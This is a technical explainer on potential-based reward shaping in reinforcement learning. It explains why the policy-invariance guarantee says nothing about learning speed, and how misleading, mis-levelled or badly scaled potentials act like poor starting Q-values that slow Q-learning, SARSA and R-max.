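# Misleading or badly scaled potential functions that slow reinforcement learning

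## Potential functions and the guarantee that says nothing about learning speed

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer guesses how promising each situation is, and a formula turns those guesses into extra rewards that arrive long before the real one. A theorem from 1999 guarantees that these extra rewards never change which behaviour is best. The theorem holds however bad the guesses are, but it puts no limit on how long the program takes to find that behaviour. Poor guesses can slow learning badly, or stall it for longer than any practical training run.

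### States, rewards and Q-values

Researchers call the learning program the agent. At every step the agent is in some state (a square of a maze, say), takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

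The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

Many tasks come in episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze. An episode ends when it reaches a terminal state, which the task's rules define, or when a time limit cuts it off, which is called truncation. Other tasks never end, and discounting keeps their return finite. Two simple reward schemes are standard in experiments. A step reward gives −1 for every step, so the best policy is the quickest one. A goal reward gives +1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

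A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. The algorithm known as Q-learning revises one such estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted maximum Q-value in the next state) and the old one. Each update reduces this difference by a fraction α, the learning rate. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next.

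The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions based on its Q-values. Under the common epsilon-greedy rule, it picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Only the differences between Q-values within a state affect this choice, so adding 5 to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the agent's behaviour there.

Learning is slow when rewards are rare. If the only reward is 1, given at the goal, and every Q-value starts at 0, the agent wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that success raises only the Q-value of the last move, to 0.1. A second trip along the same route raises the Q-value of the move before it to 0.009.

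### Paying for progress

A designer who knows roughly where the goal lies can reward the agent for getting closer. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

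Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a guess at how promising the state is. Every step then earns a shaping reward on top of the task's own reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a promising state pays, and leaving it costs.

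Suppose a corridor has five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and the potential equals the position, so 4 is the most promising. With γ = 0.9, moving from 2 to 3 earns 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and moving back earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. The second reward comes one step later and is discounted, so the round trip earns 0.7 + 0.9 × (−1.2) = −0.38. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives the general rule that a loop of L steps from state s earns a discounted total of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which here is (0.81 − 1) × 2 = −0.38.

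A one-sided bonus, by contrast, adds 1 for each step up the corridor and subtracts nothing for steps down. An agent that shuttles between positions 2 and 3 forever collects about 5.3 in discounted bonuses, while one that walks straight to 4 collects 1.9. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 20 agents on two small navigation tasks with a one-sided bonus of this type, and none of them learned to reach the goal.

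### Why the ranking of policies survives

In a task that never ends, the proof needs only one sum. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping rewards over the first T steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state, and the sum collapses like a folding telescope to

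γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the γᵀ term shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a state s by the same amount, −Φ(s). If one policy had a return of 7 from s and another had 4, the first policy's return is still 3 higher after shaping.

Three very different ways of leaving position 2 in the corridor confirm this. An agent that moves into the wall at either end stays where it is.

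| Behaviour from position 2 | Shaping rewards in order | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Right to 4, then against the wall for ever | 0.7, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4, … | −2 |
| Left to 0, then against the wall for ever | −1.1, −1.0, 0, 0, … | −2 |
| Back and forth between 2 and 3 for ever | 0.7, −1.2, 0.7, −1.2, … | −2 |

The cancellation happens along each path separately, so randomness in the agent's movements doesn't affect it. It also holds for every policy, not only the best one. From this, Klassen (2016) concludes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop may give a positive reward, but the sum prevents a policy from raising its total return by looping.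 Tasks that end need an extra rule for the potential of terminal states.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the task, a designer who uses any other form of bonus risks making a worse policy optimal. This result and the guarantee, called policy invariance, together explain why potentials became the standard way to add hints.

### What the guarantee leaves open

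Policy invariance holds for any potential function, even one with random values. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the potential is, so it guarantees nothing about learning speed.

Shaping can change how fast an agent learns without changing the optimal policy because of the way the agent updates its estimates. The −2 in the table is a sum over an infinite future, whereas a Q-learning agent updates after each step from one reward and its current estimates. Suppose that every Q-value starts at 0, α is 0.1 and the task itself has given no reward yet. Trying each move once from position 2 sets the Q-value of going right to 0.07 and that of going left to −0.11, so an epsilon-greedy agent will mostly go right. If Φ is instead minus the position, the same two tries give −0.07 for right and 0.11 for left, and the agent will mostly go left, toward the wrong end. The shaping rewards cancel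 in the agent's estimates only after updates have carried the later terms back to the earlier states, which can take many visits.

The online textbook chapter *Reward shaping* gives the usual convergence result, that shaped Q-learning reaches the optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and adds that the potential may lengthen or shorten the time this takes. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which first appeared in 2003, had already warned that a badly chosen potential can lead to poor learning because it acts as a set of starting Q-values.

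There is still little theory on how fast agents learn with shaped rewards. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) found that earlier analysis had mostly been limited to proofs of policy invariance or empirical observation. They proved that a guess within a known factor of the true values can reduce how much of the task an agent must explore. For instance, if an agent starts in the middle of a maze, a good guess can let it avoid exploring the half without the goal. However, their algorithm uses the guess to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its value estimates rather than adding F to the reward, so the proof does not bound how long Q-learning or SARSA with a potential will take to learn.

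Even with the same potential function, learning speed can depend heavily on the initial Q-values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner, using the true optimal value of each state as the potential. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent converged quickly, although its performance took much longer to settle. When they started at −1 or 1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps, even though the potential and the optimal policy were unchanged.

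Khabibullaev and Dandekar held the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. Their agents were neural networks that saw a 5-by-5 patch of a 9-by-9 grid and trained for three million steps, with ten runs per condition. They scored each run by the area under its curve of success rate over training, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a grid with a single wall, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal lowered the average score from 0.94 without shaping to 0.82. On a grid with a strip of lava instead, a potential based on the shortest safe path raised the average from 0.44 to 0.79. Both differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The policy-invariance guarantee applied equally to both potentials, apart from a small term due to the time limit. Two small tasks and one choice of training settings cannot show how common slowdowns are.

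### Four ways to get a potential wrong

A potential can be wrong in its level, sign, content or scale. The table shows how each fault affects the same two moves in the corridor.

| Potential | Fault | Move from 2 to 3 | Move from 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | None | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Position + 10 | Level | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| −Position | Sign: reversed | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Position − 4 | Sign: negative values, correct ranking | 1.1 | −0.8 |
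| 0, 1, 3, 2, 4 at positions 0 to 4 | Content | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 × position | Scale | 70 | −120 |

The designer changes the level by adding a constant offset to the potential of every non-terminal state, which leaves comparisons between these states unchanged. But an offset of c lowers each shaping reward by (1 − γ)c. Adding 10 in the corridor therefore lowers the shaping reward for every move by 1, so a step in the right direction now earns a negative one.

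A potential can have the "wrong sign" in two easily confused senses. It can be reversed, giving the highest values to the worst states and sending the agent the wrong way. It can also rank every state correctly but have only values of zero or below, as when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal. In the corridor, that potential is position − 4, which is the original with an offset of −4. Any problems it causes come from the effect of discounting on negative values, not from misranking states.

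Content means which states the potential favours. In the table's example, the potential is higher at position 2 than at position 3, so the agent receives a penalty of 1.2 for a step it must take to reach 4. Walls cause this error in practice when the potential is based on straight-line distance, which gives a high value to a dead end right next to the goal. The extreme case is a reversed potential, which gets every comparison between states wrong.

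Scale is the size of the differences in potential between states, and a scale factor τ multiplies the whole potential. Setting τ = 100 keeps the ranking and the sign of every shaping reward in the corridor, but if the task's reward for reaching the goal is 1, the shaping reward for a single step is 70. With τ = 0.001, the shaping reward for the same step is 0.0007, so small that even slight noise in the task's own rewards can hide it.

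## How a potential acts as a set of starting value estimates

Wiewiora proved that giving an agent the shaping reward F affects its learning in the same way as adding each state's potential to the agent's starting Q-values for that state and giving no shaping reward. A bad potential is therefore a bad first estimate, and the agent needs experience to overwrite it. The amount it needs depends heavily on the learning rate.

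### Two learners that make the same updates

Wiewiora compares two Q-learning agents. Learner L starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives F on top of the task's reward. Learner L′ starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task's reward. Both use the same α and γ and go through the same sequence of experiences (a state, an action, a reward and a next state). Wiewiora proves that every Q-value then changes from its starting value by the same amount in both learners.

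The proof is by induction. Write D(s, a) for the total change so far in L's Q-value. Before the first experience nothing has changed in either learner, so the claim holds. Suppose it still holds after some number of experiences:

L: Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + D(s, a)

L′: Q′(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) + D(s, a)

Both learners now take action a in state s, receive r and land in s′. The bracketed term in the update of L′ is

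r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

= r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

The potential Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum:

= r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

= r + F(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The last line is the bracketed term in L's update, including the shaping reward. Each learner multiplies this term by α and adds the result to the same entry, so the changes remain equal after the new experience. This step requires F to have the same discount factor as the update rule.

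The corridor from the previous section, with the potential equal to the position, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and no task reward, gives these updates:

| Experience, in order | Q-value in L (starts at 0) | Q-value in L′ (starts at Φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Move from 2 to 3 | 0 → 0.07 | 2 → 2.07 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | 0 → −0.11 | 2 → 1.89 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0 → 0.0863 | 1 → 1.0863 |

In both learners, the Q-value of going right at position 2 is now 0.18 higher than that of going left. Wiewiora calls an action rule advantage-based if it depends only on differences between Q-values in the same state. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann soft-max rules all qualify. Boltzmann soft-max picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its Q-value. Under any of these rules, L and L′ have the same probability of taking each action next.

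Over many runs, the two learners have identical average learning curves, although chance will separate two individual runs. They have the same probabilities for their first action, and therefore for their first experience, their second action, and so on. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the equivalence theorem's conditions as unrealistically strict because the theorem assumes that both learners receive the same sequence of samples, but the average curves match without that assumption.

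The result also holds for SARSA and for versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces, which spread each update back over recently visited states. For tasks with a finite table of states, Wiewiora advised initializing the table with the potential and leaving the rewards unchanged.

Since L′ has to learn the true optimal values Q\*, the error at the start is

Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) − Q\*(s, a)

This explains why Müller and Kudenko's agent failed to converge on their grid with a perfect potential and starting Q-values of 1. By the theorem, it learned like an unshaped agent whose estimate for the best action in every state was exactly 1 too high. The true values in that task lie between 0 and 1, so the error was at least as large as any value the agent had to learn.

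### The cost of overwriting one estimate

The visit and sweep counts from here on are calculations from the update rule, not published measurements. The simplest case is an action with a fixed target, such as a move that ends the episode with a known reward. Each visit removes a fraction α of the error, so after n visits the remaining error is the original multiplied by (1 − α)ⁿ. At α = 0.1, an error of 100 takes 66 visits to fall below 0.1.

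Many proofs of convergence assume a learning rate that falls over time, for example 1/2 on the first visit, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. The first visit then leaves 1/2 of the starting error, the second leaves 2/3 of what remained, the third leaves 3/4 of that, and so on, so 1/(n + 1) of the starting error remains after n visits. The estimate is the average of the starting value and the n targets seen so far. A starting error of 100 takes 999 visits to fall to 0.1.

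| Starting error | Visits at α = 0.1 | Visits at α = 0.01 | Visits with rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 459 | 99 |
| 100 | 66 | 688 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 1,146 | 99,999 |

With a constant rate of 0.1, making the error 100 times larger adds 44 visits. With the averaging rates it makes the wait about 100 times longer. A badly scaled potential can therefore be a nuisance under one schedule and ruinous under another. (If the averaging schedule begins at 1 instead of 1/2, the first visit erases the starting value completely, but only where the target is fixed.)

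These are visits to a single action in a single state. A 25-by-25 grid with four moves has 2,500 such pairs, and 66 visits to each would take 165,000 steps. An agent rarely has to correct all their Q-values, since it only needs them to be accurate enough to rank the actions along its route. The accuracy required depends on the task's rewards. With a goal reward and γ = 0.99, a step towards the goal and a step away from it differ in value by about 0.02 near the goal, so a remaining error of 0.1 in either value can reverse their order.

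### Errors shared by many states

Most targets in Q-learning change during training because the algorithm bootstraps, building the target for one state from its own estimate for the next. If that estimate is also wrong, the agent updates the first state's estimate toward an inaccurate target.

Suppose that a task never ends and that every Q-value is too high by the same amount e. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is then too high by γe. If the agent updates every Q-value once, in what is called a sweep, the new error is

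(1 − α)e + αγe = [1 − α(1 − γ)]e

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each sweep removes a thousandth of the remaining error, so reducing the error from 100 to 0.1 takes about 6,900 sweeps instead of 66. With γ = 0.9, it takes 688.

A shared error takes the longest to disappear. In *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance*, Devraj and Meyn (2020) analysed Q-learning close to its solution in continuing tasks with a unique best policy. They found one pattern of error that decays at a rate proportional to 1 − γ, and proved that all others decay faster. For example, if one estimate in a two-state loop is too high by e and the other is too low by e, each state's target lies on the other side of the correct value from its estimate. Each sweep then multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 + γ), and 32 sweeps are enough.

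Tasks that end are easier in this respect because the value of a terminal state is known to be zero, which gives the last move a fixed target. The correction then spreads backward from the end. In a one-way corridor with the same α and γ, an error of 100 shared by every state falls to 0.1 after 66 sweeps at the last position, 89 at the one before it and 108 at the one before that.

Agents choose actions by comparing value estimates, so an error shared by all the estimates would never affect a choice if the agent learned in perfect sweeps. Real agents update one action at a time, which lets a shared error affect their choices. Suppose every estimate is 100 too high, the true values are zero, γ is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first update lowers the chosen action's estimate to 99.9 and leaves the untried actions in the same state at 100. The agent then prefers an untried action only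 because it is untried, an effect known as an optimistic start.

Experiments with continuing tasks suggest that having to learn a large constant shared by all the values does hurt learning. In *Reward Centering* (2024), ordinary Q-learning performed worse as the discount factor approached 1, over a broad range of learning rates, while the size of its learned values rose sharply. A version that removed most of the shared constant by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward did not degrade. The constant came from the task's rewards and not from a potential, but a potential at the wrong level leaves the agent with the same kind of error to correct.

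Devraj and Meyn proposed a related correction, relative Q-learning, which subtracts a multiple δ of a reference Q-value (or of a weighted average of Q-values) from every target. Each sweep then multiplies an error shared by all Q-values by 1 − α(1 − γ + δ). With δ = 1, the same reduction in error takes 65 sweeps instead of 6,900.

### Learning-rate schedules and the size of the error

There is a fair amount of theory on how long Q-learning takes to forget where it started. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) bounds the part of the error due to initialisation by multiplying the starting error by 1 − (1 − γ)α at every update, the same factor as for an error shared by all states. Putting different schedules into that product gives the number of sweeps needed to bring a shared error down to 0.1 when γ = 0.99:

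| Learning rate at sweep k | Sweeps from an error of 100 | Sweeps from an error of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1 | 6,900 | 11,500 |
| 0.1, falling in a straight line to 0 at the last sweep | 13,800 | 23,000 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) | 99,900 | 10 million |
| 1/k^0.6 | 1.3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1/k | about 10³⁰⁰ | about 10⁵⁰⁰ |

Under the rate 1/k, used in the last row, the remaining fraction of the error is roughly (1/k)^(1 − γ), which with γ = 0.99 is the hundredth root of 1/k. In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved that the convergence time under this schedule depends exponentially on 1/(1 − γ), and gave a simple example showing that this dependence is inherent in the schedule. They also proved that the dependence is only polynomial for rates of 1/k^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1.

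Rescaling the 1/k schedule by 1 − γ avoids the extreme slowdown, but the time needed to correct the starting error still grows in proportion to its size, so a potential 100 times too large takes about 100 times longer to correct.

A constant rate does best in the table, which leaves out noise. When rewards or movements are random, chance results keep shifting the estimates if the rate is constant. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) finds that the average squared error then shrinks geometrically to a level proportional to α and stays there. A smaller α lowers that level but also slows the forgetting of the starting estimates.

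The straight-line schedule is an attempt to get both. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (2026) proves that an agent using it forgets its starting values exponentially fast and still settles on the right answer, provided that the designer fixes the length of training in advance. In its bound on the number of samples, the starting error appears only inside a logarithm:

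log(|Q₀ − Q\*| / ε) / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the accuracy wanted. A separate term covers the noise, and it doesn't depend on the starting values at all. If high accuracy is the aim in a very random task, that term can dwarf the cost of a bad potential. (The theorem also requires a low initial rate, below about 0.01 when γ = 0.99, so the row in the table that starts at 0.1 falls outside it.)

I would not read such bounds as forecasts of training time.

 

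Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, describes existing finite-sample bounds in reinforcement learning as very loose. Most of the analyses behind the schedules in the table also assume that every Q-value is updated at every step. A shaped agent's actions determine which states it visits, and a misleading potential can keep it away from the states whose estimates most need correcting. The sweep counts are therefore closer to a best case than to a typical one.

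### Where the equivalence breaks down

Some action rules depend on the absolute size of the Q-values. Suppose both learners pick actions in proportion to their Q-values, and L has values of 1 and 3 in a state with a potential of 10. L picks the better action 75% of the time, while L′, with values of 11 and 13, picks it 54% of the time. The two learners soon have different experiences, so the theorem no longer applies to them.

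When a neural network approximates the Q-values, it computes them all from one set of weights, so their starting values are difficult to set, as Müller and Kudenko note. Even if a designer trains the network to output the potential at the start, updates in one state will disturb the estimates in unvisited states, whereas F uses the exact potential at every step. The proof's algebra still works if the agent adds a fixed Φ(s) to the network's output, because the bracketed terms are then equal again, and so are the changes to the weights. Wiewiora left continuous state spaces as an open question, but suggested that shaping might still help there because the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's representation cannot express.

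The equivalence fails outright when the potential changes during learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that policy invariance survives such changes if F uses each state's potential at the time the agent entered it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

They also proved that no set of starting values can reproduce the agent's behaviour. L′ starts with the potentials from before training, and later changes to them do not affect its updates. If the potential of the next state has risen from 3 to 13, then with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the update in L is larger than the one in L′ by 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9. This extra amount is added only to the value of the action just taken, so it can change which action ranks highest in the current state. For a single agent that meets the usual conditions for convergence, any difference in the highest-ranked action is temporary.

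Devlin and Kudenko tested an extreme case in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received −1 per step and +100 at the goal, and trained for 1,000 episodes at α = 0.05 and γ = 1, with 100 repetitions. One version drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a state. Another drew it between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which tended to give higher potentials to states further away. Both versions learned the 41-step route but took longer than the agent without shaping. An agent only has to overwrite the error in a fixed potential once, but these agents received new errors at every step, many far larger than the step reward.

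## Optimistic and pessimistic starts created by a potential

A fixed potential leaves errors in the agent's starting values, and the direction of an error matters as much as its size. Values that start too high encourage the agent to try new actions, while values that start too low keep it repeating the few it has tried. The boundary between these two behaviours depends on the task's reward and the discount factor.

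### The break-even value

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006), in *Reward function and initial values*, located the boundary by writing out the first update an agent makes. Suppose that every Q-value starts at the same number Q₀ and that every step earns the same reward r until the agent reaches the goal. The agent tries an action for the first time and lands in a state it has not yet updated. The highest Q-value there is still Q₀, so the tried action's new value is

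Q₀ + α[r + γQ₀ − Q₀] = Q₀ + α(1 − γ)[r/(1 − γ) − Q₀]

The value rises if it started below r/(1 − γ) and falls if it started above. This threshold is the return of an agent that collects r forever without reaching the goal. It is 0 under a goal reward, and −10 under a step reward of −1 with γ = 0.9.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the reward r is 0. An initial action value of 1 is optimistic. Trying an action once lowers its value to 0.99, so the agent works through the untried actions before it repeats any. Matignon and colleagues call this systematic exploration. An initial value of −1 is pessimistic. One try raises it to −0.99, above every untried action, so the agent goes back to what it has just done, which they call "moving round in circles". If the initial value is 0, it doesn't change, and the agent wanders at random until it first reaches the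 goal.

The pessimistic agent's loops become harder to leave with time. If the agent moves back and forth between two squares, about 65 round trips raise the values of both actions from −1 to −0.5, while untried actions stay at −1. If a random move then puts the agent in a neighbouring square, trying the action that leads back to the loop raises that action's value to −0.945, because the loop now has a higher estimated value than its surroundings. Trying an action that leads to a new square raises its value only to −0.99. The agent's estimates therefore favour returning to the loop.

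By Wiewiora's theorem, a potential of −1 in every non-terminal state affects an agent whose Q-values start at 0 in the same way as starting those Q-values at −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step between non-terminal states earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1. If the task gives −1 per step, a potential of −20 adds 2 and makes the total +1. When the potential differs between states, the first try of an action raises its Q-value if the task reward r plus the shaping reward F is positive, and lowers it if the sum is negative. A single potential can therefore encourage the agent to repeat some moves and abandon others.

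### Uniform starts in a maze and a pendulum

Matignon and colleagues tested their analysis in a 20-by-20 maze with many walls, one starting square and one goal. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Each move took the agent to the intended square 60% of the time, and otherwise to a random one of the four squares around it. They averaged 50 runs for each starting value.

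Optimistic agents found the goal faster than randomly wandering ones in the first trials, because they searched every corner of the maze. After some trials, however, they always took more steps to reach it, and agents with higher starting values kept exploring more. This happened because untried actions started with values above what even the best action was worth. The goal was at least 24 moves from the start, so even if every move had succeeded, the best first action would have been worth no more than 0.9²³, or about 0.09. An untried action that starts at 0.5 ranks above it until updates lower its value enough. Far from the goal, each sweep of updates removes only 1% of the excess, so this takes about 170 sweeps, compared with about 12 from a start of 0.1.

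Matignon and colleagues published no curve for pessimistic starts because those agents took too long to reach the goal. Their companion paper, *Improving Reinforcement Learning Speed for Robot Control*, explains that the agent circled in one area while the values there slowly approached zero. This account describes failed runs and doesn't measure the delay, but the failure is striking in a maze where 40% of moves were partly random.

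Their second task was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build momentum. The agent received 1 whenever the pendulum was within 45 degrees of upright and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.97. Over ten runs of 10,000 trials, agents with starting values of 0 had great difficulty learning the task, and starting values of 0.1 shortened the time to the first success. Whatever their starting values, all the agents eventually kept the pendulum upright for about 14 of the 20 seconds in a trial.

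One variant rewarded the height of the pendulum's tip at every moment, from −1 at the bottom to +1 at the top, with all Q-values again starting at 0. This starting value was below the local break-even value above the horizontal, where the reward is positive, and above it below the horizontal, where the reward is negative. The agent explored systematically in the lower half but moved in circles in the upper half, where it most needed to learn. Matignon and colleagues called the result disappointing.

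They recommended starting values slightly above the break-even level, rising gently towards the goal. In the maze, a bump that peaked at only 0.001 led to much faster learning than a uniform start of 0. The bump loses its influence as the agent learns, unlike the distance-based reward they also tried, which can trap an agent in dead ends. The companion paper describes potential-based shaping as risky and this bump as preferable, but by Wiewiora's theorem the bump is itself a potential.

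### Exponential and polynomial search times

A bad start can make the search much longer. Suppose a corridor takes 20 forward moves to cross, and the only other action in each state sends the agent back to the beginning. An agent that chooses at random needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes 2²¹ − 2 steps on average, or about 2.1 million. Each forward move added to the corridor roughly doubles that average.

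Earlier researchers had concluded that agents without prior knowledge needed an augmented learning method to avoid such exponential times. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that ordinary Q-learning avoids them with either of two simple changes, penalising every action or changing the starting values.

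Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993) that a greedy agent with a step reward, starting values of 0 and a learning rate of 1 reaches a goal in a number of steps that grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of states. This holds in a deterministic task where every state can be reached from every other. No method that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on n³ in the worst case by more than a constant factor. In their example of a hard task, each state has actions leading back to all the earlier states and only one leading forward. An agent that happens to try the forward action last in every state takes at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. The random agent in the corridor takes more than ten times as many steps to get through 21 states.

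When γ is below 1, starting with positive Q-values is equivalent to adding a penalty on every step. Suppose the task gives no reward before the goal and every Q-value starts at a positive number c. By Wiewiora's theorem, the agent learns as if its Q-values started at 0 and it received the shaping reward from a constant potential c. That reward is −(1 − γ)c on every step. Before the agent finds the goal, the size of this penalty does not affect which action ranks highest, so Koenig and Simmons's bound holds for any positive c.

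Wiewiora warns against badly chosen potentials because an agent whose starting values lie below the optimal ones may need exponential time to find a goal. The danger is somewhat narrower, because for the first visit to the goal, uniform starting values need only exceed the break-even value, which can be well below the optimal value. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, the optimal value ten steps from the goal is about −6.5, while the break-even value is −10.

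### Settling for the first reward

An agent that has reached a goal once may not have found the best route, or the best goal. Suppose the shortest route under a goal reward takes 10 steps, but the agent first learns one that takes 14. With γ = 0.9, the longer route is worth 0.25 and the shorter one 0.39. If all Q-values started at 0.2, untried actions look worse than the learned route, and the agent can discover the shorter one only through a random move. If they started at 0.5, the agent keeps trying alternatives until their estimates fall.

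For a state ten steps from the goal, with γ = 0.9, the ranges are:

| Uniform start, goal reward | Uniform start, step reward | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Below −10 | Repeats the first actions it tried |
| 0 to 0.39 | −10 to −6.5 | May settle for the first route it finds |
| Above 0.39 | Above −6.5 | Keeps trying alternatives until their estimates fall |

Researchers call starting values admissible when none is below the true optimal value. Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, compared such starts with lower ones on a chain of states with a reward of 10 at one end and 1 at the other. Only one action led towards the 10, and all the others led towards the 1. They used α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 for each starting condition. Agents with low starts, whether at 0 or at random values below the optimum, quickly settled on the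 reward of 1 and took an extremely long time to leave it. These agents did worse than one that chose all its actions at random during learning, and the gap between them and agents with admissible starts grew exponentially with the length of the chain.

On a version of the chain with a single goal, however, the non-zero low start beat the admissible one because the admissible estimates had to fall further. As the chain got longer, both learning times grew at roughly the same rate. A start of 0, which is break-even in this task, did no better than random choice. So a potential that underestimates the true values may save time when there is only one goal, provided it stays above break-even.

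An admissible start gives weaker protection in random tasks. An unlucky series of rewards can push a good action's estimate below its true value, and a greedy agent may then never try the action again. Lim and DeJong proved that, with admissible starts and a small enough constant learning rate, each update leaves the estimates no more than a chosen tolerance below their true values with high probability. For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% probability, their formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0000005, whereas their experiments used 0.05. In random tasks, an agent with a high potential therefore still needs some random exploration.

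### Unknown states in R-max

Some model-based algorithms, such as R-max, build optimism into their planning. R-max records where each action leads and what reward it gives, and uses this model to plan. Until it has tried an action often enough, it assumes that the action leads to an imaginary state worth Vmax, the largest possible return. If the maximum reward per step is 1 and γ = 0.9, Vmax is 10. This assumption supports the guarantee that R-max will behave nearly optimally after a polynomial number of samples. Without it, the planner could permanently avoid an unexplored area.

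In *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008) adapted shaping to this setting so that a designer's knowledge could direct exploration. They argued that the potential must be admissible, meaning that Φ(s) is at least the optimal value of s for every state s. With an inadmissible potential, the planner might rate an unknown neighboring state at its potential of 4 when its true value is 8 and the best known route is worth 5. The agent would then always take the known route and never collect the evidence about the unknown state needed to correct the error.

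Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this condition is stricter than necessary and traced it to a mistakenly added Vmax term in the earlier derivation. If a path reaches its first unknown state s_N after N steps, its shaped return is

U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where U is R-max's unshaped estimate, which already contains γᴺVmax. The planner therefore rates an unknown state at Vmax + Φ(s_N). Since Vmax is at least as high as any true value, a potential of zero or more cannot make the rating too low. In the example, the neighbouring state scores 10 + 4 = 14 and the agent visits it. A potential of −7 would bring the score down to 3, and the agent would again pass by a state worth 8. A designer who uses minus the distance to the goal as the potential could easily make this mistake.

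Grześ also found that the potentials of known, non-terminal states, however good or bad, have no effect on R-max's exploration. The planner solves its whole model at once, so those terms cancel immediately, whereas in Q-learning they cancel only through repeated visits. To direct exploration, the designer only needs to give higher potentials to the more promising unknown states.

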